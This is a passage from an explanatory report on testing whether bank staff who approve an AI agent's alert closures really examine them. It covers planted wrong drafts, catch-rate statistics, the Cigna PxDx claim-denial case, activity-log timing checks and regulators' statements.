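Here r₁ is the original reliability and r₂ is the reliability with *k* times as many tests. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person, takes about 214 tests in total, and reaching 0.9 takes about 480.

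The number of tests needed for 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, as hit rates rose and most screeners scored close together near the top. The data can't show whether screeners became better at the job or just more familiar with the images. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended pooling many results and keeping a large, representative library of images.

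The Welsh laboratories that added known abnormal slides to those awaiting a rapid re-screen used the same idea to check their second readers. Castanon doesn't report how many of the planted slides the re-screeners found. Planting slides directly measures the share of abnormal slides that re-screeners miss, which other laboratories could only estimate. A bank could likewise give a QA re-reviewer 20 closures known to be wrong. She would find about 16 if her catch rate were the 80 per cent assumed in the worked calculation, but only five or six if it were the 27 per cent estimated for smears.

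### Building a planted alert

To test approvers, a bank needs alerts with wrong drafts. It could prepare them in five steps.

A planted test case starts with a past alert whose right answer is settled. Suppose that last year an investigator found the caterer's owner paying cash into his personal account, and the bank filed a SAR. Two experienced people should separately agree that the evidence available at the time called for escalation. If they disagree, the alert is unsuitable, because an approver might have good reason to dismiss it.

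Next, the bank needs a plausible wrong draft, and the agent is probably the best source. If the bank reruns the agent without access to the owner's account, the agent should write its usual fluent paragraph about festivals and recommend dismissal. Drafts that QA has already found to be wrong are even better, because they contain the agent's real mistakes. A bank with an automatic checker could also use a few of the faulty drafts that the checker catches, without correcting them.

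The third step, placing the alert in the normal queue, is harder for a bank than for an airport. All the evidence a screener needs is in one image, but an approver may open several systems. The bank has to change the names and dates consistently in all of them and hide last year's escalation. It also has to make sure the approver can find the owner's account if she looks. Otherwise she could search properly, find nothing and fail the test.

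One way around this is to use a new alert that an investigator has already decided to escalate. The approver receives the same alert with a draft that wrongly recommends closing it, while the investigator continues with the case. All the records are real and current, but the bank has to work through many harmless alerts to find one worth escalating, unless its automatic checks can identify likely candidates.

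The bank must then stop the approval from taking effect. A marker hidden from the approver makes the system record her answer without closing anything. If she escalates the alert, the system ends the test before an investigator spends time on it. Either way, it then reveals the test and shows her the evidence against the draft. Because the bank has already dealt with the real case, a fault in this mechanism wouldn't leave a suspected crime unreported.

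Finally, the bank scores the approver's response. Rejecting the draft or escalating the alert counts as a catch, and asking for the owner's records should too. An approver who escalated everything would get a perfect score, so the bank also has to check how many harmless alerts she escalates. Some airports can measure false alarms by showing screeners complete, prepared images of harmless bags, and a bank could do the same by planting correct drafts.

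### What five planted drafts can show

If an approver's catch rate is *c*, her chance of missing all of *n* planted drafts is

(1 − c)ⁿ

The careful approver in the worked calculation catches 70 per cent of wrong drafts, so she has a 0.24 per cent chance (0.3⁵) of missing all five planted drafts. A rubber-stamper always misses all five, so a score of zero is about 410 times as likely from a rubber-stamper as from the careful approver. If a manager had thought that one approver in 20 was rubber-stamping, a score of zero would raise the estimated chance that this approver is doing so from 5 per cent to about 96 per cent.

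The formula does not include the agent's error rate, which is the method's main advantage over sampling. To find five wrong drafts, QA has to re-investigate an average of 250 files when the agent is wrong in 2 per cent of drafts, and 2,500 when it is wrong in 0.2 per cent. Planting five wrong drafts among an approver's 1,000 adds only half a per cent to her work, whatever the agent's error rate.

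Five drafts are much less useful for detecting approvers who examine some of their alerts:

| Approver | Catch rate | Chance of missing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Examines every draft | 70 per cent | 0.24 per cent |
| Examines every other draft | 35 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Examines one in five | 14 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Examines none | 0 per cent | 100 per cent |

To distinguish the first two, with the same limits on false alarms and power as in the worked calculation, the bank needs 14 planted drafts and should act if the approver catches six or fewer. At five drafts a month, that takes about three months. Five a month is too few to rank careful approvers. If one catches 42 of 60 in a year, the Wilson interval for her catch rate runs from about 57 to 80 per cent. Airports need hundreds of tests per person for the same reason.

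A careful approver could miss all five errors if they had the same cause, so the bank should vary them. It should also include a few that anyone who opened the transactions would notice, such as a large transfer abroad that the draft doesn't mention. If a careful approver catches 95 per cent of these obvious errors, then given two, she would miss both only 0.25 per cent of the time. Two obvious errors therefore test for rubber-stamping about as well as five ordinary ones, but they would be a poor measure of how many of the agent's real mistakes she catches.

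A score of zero needs following up because a careful approver can get one by chance. In a team of ten careful approvers who each get five planted drafts a month, there is a 25 per cent chance that at least one will miss all five in some month of the year. The obvious response is to give that approver five more planted drafts. A careful approver would miss all ten about six times in a million, assuming the errors are varied enough for her misses to be independent.

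Planted drafts also help with the pay problem described earlier, which is why Yin and colleagues proposed them. If the bank paid the invented approver for each correct decision, bonuses large enough to keep her examining every draft would cost over $200,000 a month. If it paid her only for the planted drafts she caught, it would have to pay about $860 for each, or roughly $3,000 a month, and that cost wouldn't rise as the agent improved. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. But a bonus of $860 would give the approver a strong reason to learn to recognise planted drafts.

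### Whether anyone in finance does this

No bank or financial regulator appears to have published an account of planting wrong drafts among the alerts its staff review. Some banks may do it privately.

Banks can use test cases to check either their screening software or the people who review its alerts. *Fine-tune sanctions filters to compliance, risk management and operational objectives* describes a service from the payments network Swift that tests the filters banks use to screen payments and customers, including with misspelled names. If a filter misses a name, the bank learns that its software has a gap. The test also checks the bank's reviewers only if an alert it triggers goes to one of them unannounced.

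The other kind tests the AI agent. Alviere, a payments company, ran an agent from the vendor Hawk on alerts that analysts had already decided. According to Hawk, the agent escalated every alert that the analysts had confirmed as suspicious and closed 98 per cent of those they had judged false positives. A bank that has run such a trial already has a collection of decided alerts, and any suspicious ones its agent wrongly closed would make good planted cases.

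Data protection authorities have come closer to recommending the method. EDPS (2025) names threat image projection as a way to keep people engaged when they oversee automated decisions. The later EDPS checklist includes regular "red team" anomaly injections, with a record of how accurately and quickly people respond. The Dutch data protection authority, in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), suggests repeated "mystery-shopping" with misleading data or algorithmic outputs that the human assessor should reject. The ICO's *Human review* also lists mystery shopping as an option. All these documents offer the method as a suggestion, and none is specifically about financial crime.

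### Tests that are too easy or too obvious

A rubber-stamper who can recognise planted drafts will catch every one, approve the rest unread, and score better than a careful colleague. An unusual account number or a customer with no history before last month might give a test away. Approvers may also warn each other about particular cases.

Airports have the same problem, and they deal with it mainly by changing the tests regularly. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10 per cent of its images each year. The US Transportation Security Administration says in *Covert Testing* that once officers consistently spot its covert tests, the testers design harder ones. A bank could retire each planted draft after a few uses and give different ones to different approvers. It could also show some staff equal numbers of planted and genuine drafts and ask which are which. If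 they are right much more than 50 per cent of the time, the planted drafts need to be made more realistic.

Approvers who know about the tests may be more careful. This is mostly a benefit if the tests continue all year and can appear anywhere in the queue. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and one purpose of TIP is to make threats appear more often. Five planted drafts would raise the number of wrong drafts an approver sees in a month from 20 to 25 with the invented team's first agent, and from two to seven with the better one. But an approver may relax after finding a test. Screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep doing covert tests alongside TIP.

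It is harder to make planted errors as difficult to spot as the agent's real ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who missed hidden defects were often highly confident. An approver might catch every planted draft with an obvious contradiction and still miss most of the hidden errors. Using the agent's past mistakes helps, but the library can only include kinds of error that someone has noticed, so the catch rate on planted drafts will probably be higher than the catch rate on real errors.

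This affects good scores much more than bad ones. An approver who misses five easy errors has almost certainly stopped looking, but one who catches all five may still need training on the hard ones.

### Customers, records and staff

Planted alerts based on past cases contain real people's financial data. Approvers already see such data, but the bank would be copying it for a new purpose, so it should at least remove names and limit how many cases it keeps. Invented customers avoid this problem if the bank can make them look real in every system. US banks must also keep suspicious activity reports (SARs) confidential, so feedback to the approver should explain the evidence without revealing whether the bank filed a SAR.

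A planted draft is a deliberately false record, and it could do damage if it were mixed with real ones. The agent might read a planted closure as a genuine earlier case and cite it to justify dismissing a later alert. Counting planted drafts with real ones would also distort the change rate and the QA results. The bank therefore needs to store them separately and exclude them from the agent's sources and from every report on real alerts. It should also keep a dated plan of the tests, so that an examiner who finds a planted draft can see why the bank wrote a false explanation.

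Staff may resent being tricked. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm openly, although it thinks an organisation can help prevent this through how it conducts and explains the monitoring. A bank could tell approvers about the tests before they begin and use the first few months' results only for training. If nine out of ten approvers miss the same planted draft, the likely cause is their training or the screen they work on, and blaming them individually would be unfair. EDPS also wants organisations to respond to failures by looking for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat.

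Managers have an incentive to make the tests easy, because a high catch rate reflects well on the whole department. In the UK, the technology company QinetiQ reviews the quality and consistency of companies' TIP image libraries for the Civil Aviation Authority and the Department for Transport. A bank's independent testers could do the same for its planted drafts by working through a few without seeing the answers and comparing the drafts with the agent's actual mistakes.

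## Cigna's claim denials and the use of activity logs

A bank has to write planted drafts, but its software may already record how long an approver spends on each real draft. In 2023, similar records suggested that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were rejecting claims far too quickly to have examined them.

### An average of 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds. For some cheap, common tests, Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checked whether the diagnosis on the claim was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the test necessary. Cigna paid the claim if it was, and otherwise sent it to one of its own doctors, who could sign a denial.

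ProPublica investigated the system with another news outlet, The Capitol Forum, and published its findings in March 2023. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor said. (That is 0.2 seconds each, so the average presumably includes some slower work or pauses between batches.)

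ProPublica doesn't explain how Cigna measured the time, but the number of denials allows a rough check. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had spent eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays on nothing else, she would have had just under ten seconds per claim. Even if the 1.2-second average is several times too low, she would not have had time to read patients' files. This check relies on Cigna's internal count of her cases, which former doctors said were all denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

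Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and said that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer statement, Cigna said it used the system for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims. It added that patients had already received their treatment and that their doctors could resubmit a rejected claim with a different diagnosis code. According to Cigna, the software matches codes without algorithms or AI, and doctors review the claims that don't match.

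Some of the denials were wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one man's vitamin D test, and seven months after the test an independent reviewer decided that it had been medically necessary. But Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so appeals would have revealed few such mistakes. The former executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. He may have been right about most of those claims, even if no doctor read any of them.

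### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. A federal judge in California dismissed their claim that Cigna owed them benefits, but allowed some of them to pursue claims about how Cigna had made its decisions (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The judge ruled that Cigna could not read this requirement as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

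At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, but Cigna disputes them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an algorithm.

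Two named plaintiffs remain after a third withdrew in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

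### What the denial letters could not reveal

A Cigna medical officer told the court that a PxDx denial letter lists the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. All of these come from the claim or from Cigna's rules, so the letter would be the same whether the doctor had studied the claim for ten minutes or never opened it. Three of the original plaintiffs had never received a PxDx letter, so the judge used the letters to work out whose claims had gone through PxDx.

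A record of how long an approver spent on an alert can expose a rubber-stamped closure even when the decision was right, because examining evidence takes time. The earlier proof that correct closures can't identify a rubber-stamper assumed that nothing in the file depends on whether the approver examined the evidence, but the time spent does depend on that.

A very low average also reveals something about individual cases. No case can take less than zero seconds, so

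share of cases that took at least *t* seconds ≤ average ÷ *t*

If Cigna's records were accurate, its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the 300,000 claims they denied. At most 12 per cent of the denials could therefore have taken ten seconds or more, and at most 2 per cent, or 6,000, could have taken a minute or more.

Cigna collected these figures to measure productivity. It sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. A bank may similarly have years of approval times that it has used only to manage workloads.

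### Reading an approver's log

For alerts, an activity log can provide four useful measures, though each suspicious pattern has a possible innocent explanation:

| Measure | Suspicious pattern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening the draft to approving it | A few seconds on an alert with 40 transactions | She has just reviewed a duplicate alert |
| Evidence opened | No records opened for most alerts | She used another system that the log doesn't cover |
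| Batch approvals | 50 approvals in ten seconds | She reviewed them one by one and submitted them together |
| Time compared with the draft's length | Long drafts take no longer than short ones | She goes straight to the transactions and hardly uses the draft |

A bank can also calculate the shortest time in which someone could plausibly have done the work:

minimum time = words in the draft ÷ reading speed + number of records × time per record

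Suppose the caterer's draft has 300 words and an approver needs to open three records: the deposits, the customer profile and last July's alert. The bank assumes that nobody reads more than 600 words a minute, over twice the pace of a typical adult, and that opening a record and absorbing any of it takes at least five seconds. The minimum review time is then 30 seconds for the draft plus 15 for the records, or 45 seconds.

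An approver who takes 12 seconds can't have checked the three records properly, let alone read the draft. If she takes 35 seconds, she could have read the draft or checked the records, but not both, and the log of what she opened should show which. Checking the records without finishing the draft would be good work. If she takes four minutes, the time alone doesn't show whether she was careful.

The assumptions should be generous to the reviewer, because the bank wants to identify only approvals that were impossibly fast. A single approval under the minimum could be a logging error, but several hundred in a month would need an explanation.

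Averages are less useful when they are high. If an approver spends five seconds on each of 99 alerts and leaves the hundredth open for an hour during lunch, her average is 41 seconds. The bank should look at the median, which is five seconds, or at the share of her approvals that took less than the minimum time.

Totals like Cigna's would not reveal rubber-stamping in the hypothetical team from the worked calculation, because an approver with 1,000 drafts and 160 working hours a month has 9.6 minutes for each, which is plenty of time. If she had 60,000 drafts, roughly the monthly number for Cigna's busiest doctor, she would have 9.6 seconds for each.

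### Why time alone is a poor measure of care

Reviewers can work quickly and still do good work. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that AI had marked as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms marked normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI. Quick approvals might likewise do little harm at a bank with an equally good agent. But reviewing an alert, unlike reading a mammogram, may require searching for other accounts.

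AI can also make people faster and more accurate. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the average time to read a brain scan fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI, and the share of aneurysms that readers found rose from 88 to 97 per cent. Taking longer doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's prediction. People took much longer when the AI gave an extremely persuasive explanation, but their overall accuracy was no better.

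An open window also doesn't prove that anyone is reading what's in it. The Canaccord employee spent an average of 13 minutes on each of 27 reports that he later admitted he had not reviewed.

Once approvers know that the bank times them, some will learn to make their reviews look longer. An approver could open 20 drafts at 9:00, approve them all at 9:20 and appear to have spent 20 minutes on each. The bank can catch this by adding up the times, which would come to 400 minutes of work in a 20-minute period. It could also count only the time when a draft is the active window, but an approver could still leave each draft on the screen while looking at her phone. Timing tests therefore work best on old logs, from before approvers knew that the times mattered.

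Using old logs this way raises legal questions. In the EU and the UK, a log of a named employee's clicks is personal data. The bank needs a lawful reason to collect it, should collect no more than necessary, and generally has to tell staff how it will use the log. If the bank told staff that the log was for computer security, using it to discipline them could be unlawful. Rules on monitoring employees vary by country and, in the US, by state. A bank would be wise to find out what it may legally do with the logs before it examines anyone's times.

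### Making careful work leave a different record

The bank could also change the approver's task so that a careful approval leaves evidence that a careless one doesn't. For example, she could see the alert and the customer's records and enter a provisional decision before the system shows her the draft.

| Her first decision | The draft | Her final decision | What QA can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
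| Dismiss | Dismiss | Dismiss | Very little |
| Escalate | Dismiss | Escalate | She resisted the draft, rightly or wrongly |
| Escalate | Dismiss | Dismiss | The draft changed her mind, so the closure deserves a re-investigation |
| Dismiss | Escalate | Escalate | The agent may have found something she missed |

Researchers use the same method to measure how AI advice affects people. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people recorded a prediction before they saw any advice, so the researchers could count how often participants switched to a correct answer from the AI. A bank could similarly count how often its approvers abandoned a correct escalation because the agent disagreed.

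A rubber-stamper can enter "dismiss" every time without looking, and she will nearly always be right. Provisional decisions also add work. If each one took two minutes, an approver with 1,000 drafts a month would need an extra 33 hours, or about a fifth of her working time.

An answer about the evidence is harder to fake. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) asked participants whether a theme was present in a text and, if so, which words supported their answer. An approver could likewise select the transactions or records that justify her decision, as long as she does so before she sees the draft's citations, which she could otherwise copy.

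A version that takes less work is to test her with the scorecard question suggested earlier, about which branch took the largest deposit, just after she approves a randomly chosen draft. The system first closes the records, then offers five possible answers. Because she can't predict which alerts will come with a question, her answers are evidence about how she handles all of them.

Suppose a careful approver answers 80 per cent of these questions correctly, while a rubber-stamper guesses and gets 20 per cent right. The bank asks each approver ten questions a month and follows up if they get five or fewer right. It would flag a rubber-stamper 99 per cent of the time and a careful approver about 3 per cent of the time. In the worked calculation, QA distinguished the two less reliably, even with 493 files. The questions also work when every draft is correct, so a better agent doesn't weaken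 the test.

The result depends heavily on the questions being fair. If careful approvers remembered only half the answers, the same rule would flag them 62 per cent of the time. The bank should vary the questions and first test them on people it knows have just examined the records.

### Experiments on deciding before seeing the AI's answer

There is some evidence that these designs would improve decisions as well as records, but none of it comes from bank alerts. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, describes earlier research on diabetes prediction in which combining the AI's explanations with guided reflection made people more accurate and less likely to over-rely on the AI. Guided reflection differs somewhat from a provisional decision, but both make people think about the case for themselves.

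*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for social science research in which people make the important choices before they can see the resulting estimates. It argues that this can substantially reduce failures when AI does much of the work. But the researchers did not observe how long people spent on each choice, so the study can't show how much time a bank would need.

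In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made estimates on their own and with AI advice. Their own estimates remained the main influence on their assisted ones, even under time pressure. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that estimating independently protected them from the AI's influence. They did rely more on the AI when short of time, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites earlier research with a similar result. A bank that asks for provisional decisions but keeps a demanding quota may therefore lose some of the benefit.

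It may also help to delay the agent's written reasons. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made the same mistake more often than people who didn't. Adding the AI's written reasoning made this worse, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect. A bank could try highlighting the relevant transactions first and showing the agent's written reasons only after the approver has recorded her own view.

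### What financial regulators have said

The data protection guidance from the ICO and EDPS described earlier comes close to asking for approval logs.

Statements about financial firms tend to be more general. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the OCC wants banks to keep human oversight in their workflows as they adopt AI. That is a much broader aim than recording what each approver opened. Monitaur's *Governing generative and agentic AI under SR 26-2* does recommend activity logging, but this is a vendor's advice and covers the agents' activity, not the approvers'.

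*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider having people approve individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They would rather make firms responsible for the whole process. Firms would still need to know whether their approvers were contributing anything. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that responded to a Financial Stability Board consultation, warned that human oversight can remain formally in place after it has degraded into routine approval.

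Regulators can also use logs that they never required a firm to keep, as FINRA did with Canaccord's logs. A bank that records its approvers' times but never looks at them could face the same criticism as Canaccord's managers.
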